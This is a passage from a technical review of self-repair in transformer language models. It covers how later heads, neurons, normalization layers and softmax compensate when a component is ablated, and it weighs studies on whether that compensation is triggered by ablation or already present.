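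This does not rule out erasure in late layers. The final MLP layer in Pythia-160M raised the correct token's logit overall but still contained neurons that lowered it. The comparison with the whole residual stream is also crude, because it will show only the erasure when a layer erases one feature and adds a new one.

Removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and Patrawala and colleagues caution that the boost they saw could come from self-repair mechanisms unrelated to the ordinary correction. The work on closed gates makes a shared mechanism more plausible, because the same damping appears in the intact model and in the response to removal. This damping may also explain some of the small shifts that Rushing and Nanda saw in 40 percent of neurons. The few neurons with large changes differ from prompt to prompt, and their changes look more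 like suppression of particular tokens. To separate the two effects, one could ablate attention heads in the models with altered gates and measure how much less of the logit their MLP layers restore.

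## Rescaling by normalization layers and softmax

Backup heads, negative heads and erasure neurons all repair a logit by changing their output. No component comes after a last-layer head in a Pythia model, yet ablating such a head often lowers the right token's logit by less than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalization accounts for part of self-repair, though they had expected attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of it. When they ablated a head and froze every later component but let the normalization factor S change, a significant part of the lost logit was restored.

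This happens mostly because removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, and S with it, which gives everything else in the stream slightly more weight.

### The formula for a head in the last layer

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then adjusts each entry with learned constants. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, leaves out the subtraction. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that neighbouring weights can absorb the subtraction and the constants, but not the division, because the divisor is different for every input.

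Rushing and Nanda's derivation starts from the logit in the intact run. Leaving out the constant b, which an ablation does not change, this is

logit = (r · w) / S

The ablation changes the head's output by ΔC. Since no later component can respond, the stream becomes r + ΔC, and the normalization factor becomes S′:

new logit = (r · w) / S′ + (ΔC · w) / S′

By definition, r · w equals S × logit, and ΔC · w equals S × ΔDE, because researchers compute direct effects with the original S. Substituting these and subtracting the old logit gives

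Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 12, S/S′ is 1.02, and the head loses a direct effect of 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.27. Without rescaling it would have fallen by 0.5, so self-repair is 0.23.

Subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives the self-repair directly:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

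The amount restored therefore depends mainly on how high the logit is and how much the stream shrinks, not on how much the head contributed. With the same logit and the same ratio, three heads of different strength get almost the same repair:

| Direct effect lost | Change in logit | Self-repair | Share of direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.14 | 0.24 | 238% |
| 0.5 | −0.27 | 0.23 | 46% |
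| 2.0 | −1.80 | 0.20 | 10% |

Even a ratio of 1.02 can matter, because logits are often much larger than direct effects. Rushing and Nanda note that a direct effect above 1 is substantial for many models, while two tokens' logits can differ by 10 or more. A ratio of 1.02 widens a gap of 10 logits by 0.2.

Since the final normalization multiplies all the logits by the same factor, it widens any lead a token already has, whether or not that token is right. It does not restore the information the head supplied. If the head was the main reason "Mary" was ahead of "John", there is little lead to enlarge without it.

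For heads in earlier layers, later components also respond, and the rescaling applies to the logit after their responses:

repair from normalization = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE + changes in later components' direct effects)

This is the remainder that Rushing and Nanda obtain when they subtract the responses of later heads and MLP layers from total self-repair.

### Why removing a head shortens the stream

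Let C be the head's output and q the rest of the stream. The squared length of the whole stream is

|q + C|² = |q|² + 2(q · C) + |C|²

Zero ablation leaves only |q|², so the stream gets shorter unless C points far enough against q to make the sum of the other two terms negative. It shortens even when C is at right angles to q. If q has length 10 and a perpendicular C has length 2, the whole stream has length √104, or about 10.2, and zeroing the head gives a ratio of 1.02.

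Resample ablation replaces the head's output with another vector instead of zero. If that vector is also 2 units long and at right angles to q, the stream keeps its length and no rescaling occurs. With a replacement of the same length, the stream shrinks only if the original output was better aligned with q. If C and q have a cosine similarity of 0.1, the original length is √108, or about 10.4, and the same resampling gives a ratio of about 1.02, compared with 1.04 for zeroing the head.

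Rushing and Nanda expect such alignment because components often support the same prediction. It should be strongest on tokens where the head has a large direct effect, since other components probably favour the right token there too. An output from an unrelated text is unlikely to be aligned this way. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that most layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B reinforce the residual stream, which is consistent with this expectation, although the result concerns whole layers rather than individual heads.

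To check this, Rushing and Nanda ablated L11H2 in Pythia-160M on a million tokens from The Pile and kept the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They chose this head because it shows the effect well. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on

- 90.66 percent of these tokens with resample ablation
- 98.75 percent with mean ablation
- 100 percent with zero ablation.

The geometry predicts this order if the average output is shorter than a typical individual output, which would put mean ablation between the other two.

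Zero ablation can shrink the stream enough to raise the right token's logit even though the head's direct effect was to increase that logit. Rushing and Nanda saw this in another last-layer head of Pythia-160M, labelled L11H10 in their text and L11H0 in their figure caption. They also report that ablating a last-layer head can shorten the stream by around 5 percent. By the formula, a 5 percent reduction raises a logit of 12 if the head's direct effect is below 0.6. Someone who looked only at the logit would conclude that the head had been lowering it.

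The size of the effect varies between heads. Zeroing L11H3 in GPT-2 small also changed S considerably, but for another head in the same layer the three ablation methods had similar effects.

### The estimate of 30 percent

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization repairs an average of about 30 percent of a head's direct effect in many layers of most of the models they tested. They took the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest and, for each token, divided the repair from normalization by the direct effect. They set negative shares to 0 and shares above 100 percent to 100 percent before averaging.

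Both choices greatly affect the result. In the table above, the three shares average 98 percent without capping and 52 percent with it, even though the logits are the same. Capping can also raise an average. For example, shares of −100, 0 and 100 percent average zero, but 33 percent if the negative share is counted as zero.

A typical token also does not necessarily get back the average of 30 percent. Rushing and Nanda point out that the average could partly reflect normalization restoring more than the whole direct effect in 30 percent of cases. They advise readers to treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists and is not trivial, rather than as a precise measurement.

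The paper calculates the 30 percent as a share of the head's direct effect, but its introduction and discussion describe it as a share of self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and the network restores 0.6, of which normalization supplies 0.3, then normalization accounts for 30 percent of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

Baroni and colleagues measured the effect of rescaling without the capping or the selection of tokens. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and calculated the change in the right token's logit twice, once with the original S and once with S recomputed. The difference between the two changes is the effect of rescaling. Over 1,000 sequences from The Pile, its average size was 49 percent of the average size of the change with S recomputed (95 percent confidence interval: 30 to 66 percent).

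This confirms that rescaling is large compared with what single heads contribute, but the 49 percent is not an estimate of repair. It ignores signs, so it counts rescaling that adds to the damage the same as rescaling that reduces it. It also corresponds to zero ablation, which usually changes S more than resampling does.

Baroni and colleagues also removed this rescaling from GPT-2 models by replacing S with a fixed average in one normalization step at a time, training the model a little further after each replacement. In the altered GPT-2 small the difference was exactly zero, while in a copy with the same extra training and normal LayerNorm it was 58 percent. The altered models predicted text almost as well as the originals, so GPT-2 does not need the rescaling that produces this kind of repair.

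However, the altered models were overconfident, which suggests S has some use in the intact model. GPT-2 medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its final MLP layer. Their outputs are large but shift all logits about equally, so they have almost no direct effect on which token has the highest logit. They work by changing S. Ablating three of them made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the version with a fixed S.

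### Lower estimates from 2026

Two studies from 2026 give normalization a much smaller part. When Ahmad and colleagues reversed the signal in the neurons behind a model's true-or-false verdict, some later neurons switched from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. If rescaling were the only cause, each contribution would change by the same factor:

new contribution = (S/S′) × old contribution

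Rescaling by a positive factor cannot change the sign of a contribution. In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron's contribution on true statements went from −2.86 to +4.08 logits, a change of 6.94, when the researchers shifted the signal four times as far as an ordinary reversal. The ratio S/S′ was 0.89, so rescaling alone would have moved the contribution toward zero by 0.315 logits, or 4.5 percent of the change.

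That was the highest share in twelve comparisons, which covered one neuron in each of three models. In half of the comparisons, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. For ordinary reversals, it never explained more than 0.6 percent of the change.

Gong and colleagues repeated their search for heads that become more important when the name movers are removed, but froze every normalization factor in GPT-2 small, including the ones inside the layers. The eight backup heads kept 81 percent of their growth in importance. The average change for the other heads went from about zero to clearly negative, so rescaling had been making them look more important too. Freezing normalization made the backup heads easier to tell apart from the rest.

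The estimates do not measure the same thing:

| Study | Intervention | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resampling single heads | Logit restored by normalization, as a share of the direct effect | About 30% |
| Baroni and colleagues | Subtracting single heads from the final stream | Average size of the rescaling effect, relative to the head's recomputed effect | 49% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Zeroing ten heads in GPT-2 XL | Share of the repair in the name margin that comes from normalization | About 14% |
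| Gong and colleagues | Zeroing three name movers | Share of the backup heads' growth that disappears when normalization is frozen | About 19% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Reversing the signal in one or two neurons | Share of a later neuron's response that rescaling could explain | At most 4.5% |

One difference between the experiments is that zeroing a head shortens the stream, whereas reversing a signal replaces the signal with another output. An exaggerated reversal can even lengthen the stream, as in the Qwen example. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not apply to ablations that delete a component, where they expect normalization to matter.

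The component being measured may matter even more. Rushing and Nanda measured the effect of rescaling on the whole logit, which includes every component's contribution, while Ahmad and colleagues measured it on one neuron. If S/S′ is 1.02, a logit of 12 gains 0.24, but a neuron's contribution of −0.4 changes by only −0.008. Ahmad and colleagues also chose neurons with strong responses, which further reduces the share due to rescaling.

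The effect of rescaling also depends on the task, because it adds less to a name margin of two or three logits than to a single logit of 12. Removing the name movers from GPT-2 small left a margin of 2.29 logits. If S had fallen by 5 percent, rescaling would account for only about 0.11 of that, compared with the 2.52 logits that the name movers had contributed directly. Most of the repair on this task therefore has to come from components that change their output.

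The results are therefore compatible. Normalization can restore a sizeable part of the logit when researchers remove a single late head that contributes little to a confident prediction. It explains little of the repair when they remove the main contributors to a small margin, and almost none of the change in a strongly responding neuron. The 30 percent figure should not be applied to the last two cases.

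### Softmax redistribution inside an attention head

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe a similar effect inside attention heads in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, and call it attention self-repair. A head turns its attention scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

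If an ablation removes token j from the calculation, the weights of the other tokens have to add up to one without it. Each of them grows by the same factor:

new weight of token k = old weight of token k / (1 − old weight of token j)

The head outputs a weighted sum of the tokens' values, the vectors it copies from them. The output therefore changes little if the tokens that gain weight carry the same information as the removed token.

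Suppose a head collects evidence that a text is about sport. The tokens "football" and "goalkeeper" each have a value of 1, and a comma has a value of 0. The scores are 2.5 for each of the two words and 0 for the comma:

| | Weight on "football" | Weight on "goalkeeper" | Weight on the comma | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| "football" removed | 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
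| Both words removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"Football" and "goalkeeper" each supply 0.48 of the output, but removing either one alone lowers the output by only 0.04. Ablating them separately would therefore make each word seem to matter little, although the output depends entirely on the two of them.

Redistribution can also make the damage worse. If "goalkeeper" had a value of −1, the two words would cancel out in the intact head. Removing "football" would then lower the output from 0 to −0.92, a drop almost twice the 0.48 that "football" had supplied.

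The same cancellation affects gradients, which estimate the effect of a very small change instead of a full removal. Let s be a token's weight and g the amount by which the final logit would change per unit of that weight. Edin and colleagues show that

gradient for the score of token j = s_j × sum over other tokens k of s_k × (g_j − g_k)

When two tokens have the same influence, g_j − g_k is zero, because moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the logit. In the example, if the final logit equals the head's output, the gradient for the score of "football" is about 0.02, all of it from the comma, while the gradient for the weight of "football" is 1.

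To find out how common this is, Edin and colleagues examined the 1 percent of attention weights with the most influence on the output in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They counted a case when at least two tokens had a weight above 0.01 and all such tokens had nearly the same influence. Every input contained such cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two highest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately.

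These counts depend on the thresholds, which the researchers chose to get a manageable set of examples. They also selected cases that had the property expected to produce the effect. The experiment is good evidence that redistribution hides the importance of some attention scores in real models, but it does not measure how much of the repair in a typical ablation study comes from softmax.

Softmax redistributes attention only when an ablation changes the scores it receives, for example by removing an earlier component that helps a head attend to "football". The head then attends more to "goalkeeper", which makes the earlier component look unimportant. If researchers instead replace the head's whole output, or set a weight to zero after the softmax, the head's other weights stay the same.

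The self-repair formula largely misses this kind of compensation because the earlier component may have no direct effect. If redistribution also keeps the logit almost unchanged, the formula gives a self-repair of about zero.

The freed weight may also go to an attention sink, a token that carries little information but receives a lot of attention from many heads. If the comma in the example were a sink with a weight of 0.5, and the two words had 0.25 each, removing "football" would lower the output from 0.5 to 0.33. Redistribution would restore only a third of what "football" had supplied, because most of the freed weight would go to the comma.

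*VisiPruner* (2025) reports a measurement of this kind in a model that processes both images and text. In one example, the experimenters removed image tokens that acted as sinks and had a total attention weight of 0.053, and the weight on sink tokens in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the text) rose by 0.051. Almost all of the freed weight moved to these other sinks. The image sinks also had unusually small value vectors, so there was little information to preserve.

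## Whether compensation is triggered by ablation or already present

Researchers disagree about how later components compensate for an ablation. Gong and colleagues write that removing a main component can activate a "dormant" backup, which has little effect in the intact model and takes over when the main component fails. Rushing and Nanda also describe later components as changing their behaviour, and doubt that self-repair has a single explanation. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that a later component always responds to the earlier one in a fixed proportion, and that an ablation only makes this response visible rather than switching it on.

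A single ablation cannot show whether it triggered the compensation or the compensation was already present, because it gives only two measurements, one with the earlier component intact and one without it. A later component that responds gradually can produce the same two measurements as one that stays idle until some threshold. To tell them apart, researchers have to weaken the earlier component in steps.

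### The dose scale

Ahmad and colleagues used a true-or-false task that paired each true statement with a false one that had the same subject and wording but a different fact, such as the wrong city. They measured the margin between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and kept only pairs where the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

The researchers use the name "core" for the one or two neurons in each model that carry about half of the verdict. Suppose a core neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to any value v then corresponds to a dose of

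λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal activation, and −1 is its activation on the partner statement. At 0 the activation is halfway between these values, so it no longer indicates which of the two statements the model is reading. Doses below −1 push the activation beyond its value on the partner statement.

For example, if the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, m is 2 and Δ is −2. Setting the neuron to 2 gives a dose of 0, and setting it to 1 gives −1.

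### Where ordinary ablations land

Any replacement value has a place on this scale, but with the usual ablation methods the experimenter does not choose it. The activations in this table are made up, and the average activation over the whole dataset is 2:

| Activation on the statement | Activation on its partner | Dose under zero ablation | Dose under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
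| 2 | −1 | −0.33 | +1 |
| 2.6 | 2.4 | −25 | −5 |

Zero ablation removes the signal only if the midpoint between the two activations is zero. For the pair with activations of 3 and 1, it moves the neuron 1.5 times as far as a full reversal does. Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose for individual pairs can differ. It changes nothing if the normal activation equals the average, and it gives an extreme dose if the two activations are almost the same, because the formula divides by their difference. In the real data, mean ablation produced doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1.

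The result of resample ablation depends on which text supplies the replacement. If the replacements come from a balanced set of similar statements, about half will have the same answer as the original and leave the dose near +1, while the rest will have the opposite answer and bring it near −1. Some of the variation between resamplings could therefore reflect a consistent response to very different doses.

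This might explain part of the scatter Rushing and Nanda found, but it would be hard to check. They used ordinary text, where a sentence has no obvious counterpart with the opposite answer, so the scale has no natural zero.

### Measuring a later component at each dose

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict at a given dose. They did this in four steps:

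1. Set the core to the chosen dose on a statement and record the margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its own core at the same dose, and record the later component's activation.
3. Repeat the run on the original statement, with the later component set to the activation from the partner.
4. Subtract the new margin from the margin in step 1.

The result is the contribution E. In the example with activations of 3 and 1, a dose of +0.5 sets the core neuron to 2.5 on the statement and 1.5 on its partner. E is positive if the later component was supporting the right answer and negative if it was opposing it. Unlike a direct effect, E includes the later component's effects through the components after it.

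At a dose of 0, the core neuron has the same value on both statements. Any difference in the later component must then come from information that reached it by another route. The researchers call the contribution at this point "own", and they propose that the contribution at other doses lies on a line:

E = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly the later component responds to the core. If γ is negative, the component's contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and the researchers call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, its contribution falls as the signal weakens, and they call it a relay.

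A neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5 7B is a strong counterweight, with an intercept (own) of about −1.8 and a slope (γ) of −1.16. The line gives a contribution of about −2.9 in the intact model, −1.8 with the core at 0 and −0.6 with the core reversed. The neuron therefore opposes the right answer in all three cases, but less strongly as the core moves from intact to reversed. It supports the right answer only when the experimenters push the core past full reversal. This is the loss of erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in late MLP layers, here measured at intermediate points as well.

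Names such as "counterweight" describe a component's slope, γ, not what it does in the intact model. One counterweight in Mistral 7B has an own value of +0.30 and a γ of −0.08, so it already supports the right answer by about 0.22, and by slightly more when the core's signal disappears.

### Results on true and false statements

Ahmad and colleagues chose which later components to test from the weights alone, before any intervention. They looked for parts of the model whose output raises or lowers the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". Most were single neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or MLP layers that write along one fixed vector. They call each of these parts a direction. They fitted a line to each direction's contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, with separate intercepts for true and false statements and one shared slope. Later they measured the contributions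 at +0.5 and −0.5 to test the line's predictions.

| Model | Directions the core can reach | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | Variance explained at ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 91% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 65% |
| All four | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | |

Of the 13 directions without a reliable slope, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. The researchers tested only directions with a recognisable link to truth or falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for the rest of the network.

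The weights partly predict the size of the slope. For each direction, the researchers compared the vector the core writes with the vectors the direction uses to read the residual stream. The better these aligned, the larger the slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The connection therefore exists before any ablation, as McDougall and colleagues found for the name movers and backup heads. But the alignment does not show whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates about as well with the direction's contribution in the intact model, so it is not specific to the slope. And a strong connection could equally produce a threshold response or a linear one.

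The line is an approximation even within the range from +1 to −1. At the two held-out doses, a curve through the three fitted points had about one sixth of the line's squared error, and joining neighbouring measurements had about a quarter. Ahmad and colleagues therefore describe the response as smooth and roughly linear, but do not claim that a line describes it better than other smooth curves. For one large counterweight in Mistral, the line fitted the first three doses fairly well but predicted the held-out doses no better than the counterweight's average did.

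Beyond full reversal, most responses level off, and only 10 of the 68 directions stay on their line. This matters for comparisons with ordinary ablation, because its doses often fall outside the range where the line holds.

The core neurons' effects are also not always additive. In Mistral, reversing both core neurons changed the opposing directions by more than the sum of the separate changes. In Gemma, the joint change was 0.43, slightly less than the sum of 0.47. The researchers attribute the excess in Mistral to the signal that still comes through one core neuron when they reverse only the other. A later component that responds only once the combined signal is weak enough would produce the same excess.

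All of this comes from one task and one answer token.

### The name movers in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name task, where Wang and colleagues had already labelled the heads. They paired each sentence with a copy in which the two names had changed places, and used two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core. Ten heads from the circuit are in later layers, where the core can influence them:

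| Head | Role | Slope γ | Standard error | Follows the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative head | −0.886 | 0.021 | Yes |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.127 | 0.010 | Yes |
| L10H2 | Backup | −0.084 | 0.006 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Backup | −0.058 | 0.005 | Yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | 0.012 | Yes |
| L11H10 | Negative head | −0.035 | 0.025 | No |
| L11H9 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.002 | Yes |
| L10H10 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.007 | Yes |
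| L10H6 | Backup | −0.012 | 0.007 | No |
| L10H1 | Backup | −0.004 | 0.006 | No |

Wang and colleagues did not include L11H6 in their original list of eight backups, although the table's source counts it as one. All seven heads that follow the line are counterweights, and L10H7's slope is seven times the next largest. This fits L10H7's known role in copy suppression.

Of the ten heads, only L11H10 has a strongly curved response. Its contribution first fell and then rose as the researchers weakened the name movers. This happened because L11H10 also responds to L10H7, which was free to change. When the researchers varied L10H7 along with the name movers, a straight line explained 97 percent of the variance in L11H10's response, up from 41 percent. A curved response therefore doesn't prove that ablation triggers a switch, since the curve can come from another component in between.

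The count of seven is not very stable. When the fit excludes the intact run, two of the reachable heads no longer have a reliable slope, and L8H10 gains one even though it comes before the core and cannot respond to it. With different reference activations, all ten reachable heads have a reliable slope.

A greater difficulty for the fixed-slope account is that L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10, the backups that behave most like name movers, have small slopes, between −0.004 and −0.018. The backup with the largest slope is L11H2, which mainly copies the wrong name in the intact model. Standing opposition is therefore easier to show for heads that already worked against the right answer than for heads that best fit the description of a dormant backup.

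When Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers, the combined direct contribution of the eight original backups roughly tripled, yet two of the eight, L10H1 and L10H6, have no reliable slope on the dose scale. The two experiments measure different quantities, and they also change the name movers differently. Zeroing removes the name movers' whole output, whereas at a dose of 0 they still write the midpoint between their outputs for "Mary" and "John". If L10H1 and L10H6 attend less to any name that the name movers copy, this midpoint output could keep suppressing the two backups' attention to both names.

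The dose scale measures only the part of the core's output that differs between the two prompts. A head that responds to the part common to both prompts could become active after zero ablation and still show a flat response on this scale. Neither study tested whether this explains the flat responses of L10H1 and L10H6.

A separate experiment on the same task also found gradual change. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much a head's effect depends on the rest of the model. They replaced the head's output in a run on the original sentence, restored it in a run on an altered sentence, and compared the two effects:

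interaction = effect of replacing the head in the original run − effect of restoring it in the altered run

The interaction is negative for backup heads, so they have a larger effect when the rest of the model is processing the altered sentence. Both views predict this, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues got a more useful result by gradually moving the outputs of six heads with different roles in the circuit from their original to their altered values. The average interaction grew roughly in a straight line, with no sudden jump. It was negative for L9H9, a name mover, and positive for L8H6, an S-inhibition head. However, the interaction for L9H9 combines the responses of everything after it, so it does not show how any single backup responds.

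Patrawala and colleagues also saw a nearly linear response between neighbouring layers, and in their case the opposition was already present in ordinary runs. This makes it plausible that many components compensate even without ablation, but they measured whole layers rather than individual components.

### What would separate the two views

Part of the disagreement is about words. For example, a head with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.1 contributes 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 in the intact model and 0.1 at a dose of 0. Gong and colleagues would be correct to call it dormant, since ablating it in the intact model has no effect, and Ahmad and colleagues would also be correct to call it a counterweight with a fixed slope.

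Real components like this exist, although the known ones are tiny. One part of an attention head in layer 22 of Llama 3 has an own value of +0.002 and a γ of −0.002. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model, but its slope is still reliable.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Their proof covers measurements of each component separately, such as its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. It does not cover the weights that connect the backup to the main component, where the difference would lie according to the fixed-slope account.

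The views make different predictions only about the steps in between. This table compares the head above with two made-up alternatives that have the same contribution at both ends:

| Dose | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slope | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Threshold between +0.5 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Slope that changes at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

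An ordinary least-squares line through the doses +1, 0 and −1 has a slope of −0.1 in all three cases, because the slope depends only on the values at +1 and −1. The 68 reliable slopes therefore show that the directions respond to the core, but not whether the response is proportional. The slopes hardly changed when the researchers added a quadratic term, but this is weak evidence for a straight line for the same reason.

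Leaving out the middle dose and predicting it from the other four shows the shape more clearly. The prediction is exact for the fixed slope, but it misses by 50 percent of the head's range for the threshold and by 38 percent for the changing slope. When Ahmad and colleagues ran this test on their real directions, the median error was 9 percent, so most of the average responses do not have a sharp threshold or a strong bend at these points.

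But an average over hundreds of prompts can be straight even if no single response is. Suppose a component contributes nothing until the dose falls below a threshold, and then contributes 0.2. If the threshold varies between prompts and is equally likely to be anywhere from +1 to −1, the average contribution is

0.2 × (1 − λ) / 2 = 0.1 − 0.1λ

This is the same line as for the head with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.1, even though the component works like a switch on every prompt.

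To test this dispute, experimenters would therefore need to follow individual prompts through many small steps. The most informative steps are just below +1, because the true/false experiment has no measurements between +1 and +0.5. If weakening the core by a tenth changes a component's contribution by about a tenth of what removing the signal does, the response was already present. If the contribution stays flat and then jumps, or starts to change only after a certain point, the loss of signal triggered the response. The experimenters would also have to hold other later components fixed, since L10H7 alone was enough to make L11H10's response nonlinear.

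Ahmad and colleagues accept that their account would fail for a component that barely responds to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. They have not found such a component but do not rule one out. The backups that most resemble name movers would be a good place to look, using an experiment that reduces both the name movers' shared output and the difference between the two names.

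## Why language models develop self-repair

Nobody removes attention heads from a language model in ordinary use, so the ability to cope with a missing head seems pointless. McGrath and colleagues write that it looks like a waste of parameters. Training changes a model's weights to improve its predictions, so one would expect training to use every component for that purpose instead of keeping some in reserve.

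Researchers have suggested that self-repair is useful during training, that it follows from the way models build up a prediction, or that it is a side effect with no use of its own. Ahmad and colleagues still called the question open in October 2026. They found the same compensation in the base versions of their four models, which had not gone through instruction training, so it must come from pretraining.

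### Dropout

Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. Since any value may be missing, the network learns not to depend too much on any single one. GPT-2's developers used a dropout rate of 10 percent, and Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had produced the backup heads.

Dropout is not a necessary cause of self-repair, because the Chinchilla-type model compensated for missing layers even though its developers trained it without any dropout. Dropout could still strengthen compensation or produce only some kinds of it, so McGrath and colleagues go too far when they say this result disproves the dropout hypothesis. Their experiment tested factual recall and removed whole layers, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 small would have developed its backup name movers without dropout.

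There are reasons to doubt that dropout contributes much to self-repair. At a rate of 10 percent, dropout removes about a tenth of the values in an output, whereas an ablation replaces a head's entire output. Models trained without dropout can also compensate strongly. When Gupta and colleagues removed the name-copying heads from Pythia-410M, another such model, it more than made up for the loss.

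A direct test would compare models that differ only in dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained such models for *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, using BERT, an older type of model that fills in missing words, and Pythia with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The dropout rates were 0, 10 and 30 percent, and some models had dropout only for the first 35 percent of training. The models without any dropout predicted text best.

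Liu and colleagues tried to change facts stored in the BERT models, rather than ablate components. MEND, an editing method that turns gradients into changes to the weights, succeeded slightly more often in models trained without dropout. They hypothesize that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so that changing one copy is not enough. A second method, ReFT, which changes internal representations instead of weights, worked about equally well in models trained with and without dropout.

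This is indirect evidence at best, because Liu and colleagues did not look for the copies, and a stored copy of a fact differs from a head that responds when another head is missing. They have released their models, so someone could ablate comparable heads in the matched Pythia models and measure whether dropout increases self-repair.

### Natural dropout

McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may produce a kind of dropout by itself, which they call "natural dropout". If gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, occasionally breaks a component, a model that can cope has an advantage until the component recovers. Self-repair would then be useful during training even if it has no use afterwards. They emphasize that this is a conjecture.

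Components do lose their functions during training. Tigges and colleagues tracked individual heads in Pythia-160M and found that L4H6 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. L5H9 was the model's main successor head, meaning it raised the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". It lost this function towards the end of training, just as L11H0 began showing more of it. The model's performance on the related tasks remained stable.

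Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may have contributed to this stability, but they did not test it. Training could instead have moved the function from one head to another by gradually changing their weights. Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, with the weights unchanged. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart, which is too far to distinguish the two processes. One could test for self-repair by ablating L4H6 at a checkpoint shortly before it stops moving names and checking whether other heads already compensate.

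The conjecture is also difficult to justify in theory, because gradient descent reduces the error on the current text and cannot train a model to handle failures that have not happened. A head that contributes nothing while the main head works receives little training signal that would improve it as a backup. It could learn the role while the main head was broken and retain it afterwards, but components would probably have to fail often for this to produce widespread self-repair.

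Some results on model size fit the conjecture. Tigges and colleagues compared circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the circuits tended to change less abruptly in the larger models. If fewer components fail in large models, those models should develop less compensation, and Gupta and colleagues found less in the largest Pythia models. However, models of different sizes differ in many other ways, and neither study measured how often components fail.

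### Damaged input

Models encounter damaged text in ordinary use. If a word is misspelled, one head might fail to recognize it while another head, using different clues, still supports the right prediction. Overlapping heads would then improve predictions on imperfect text, which could also explain why the model tolerates ablation.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models handle damaged input. They trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 attention layers and no MLP layers, on error-free number sequences such as "2, 4, 6, 8, 10". At test time, they replaced 10 to 90 percent of the numbers with zeros or other wrong numbers, always leaving the last one intact, and checked whether the model still predicted the right continuation.

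They also tested five existing language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a given passage. Here they deleted words, replaced them with words such as "the" and "of", scrambled their letters or inserted irrelevant sentences. Accuracy fell as the damage increased. Deleting or replacing words lowered it most, and inserting irrelevant sentences lowered it least.

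To see where the damage mattered, Garg and Beck ran a model on the damaged text and replaced its internal values at selected positions with those from a run on the undamaged text. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, restoring a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. A few layers later, restoring the intact positions had more effect, and by the late layers nearly all of the effect came from restoring the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The larger language models showed the same broad pattern.

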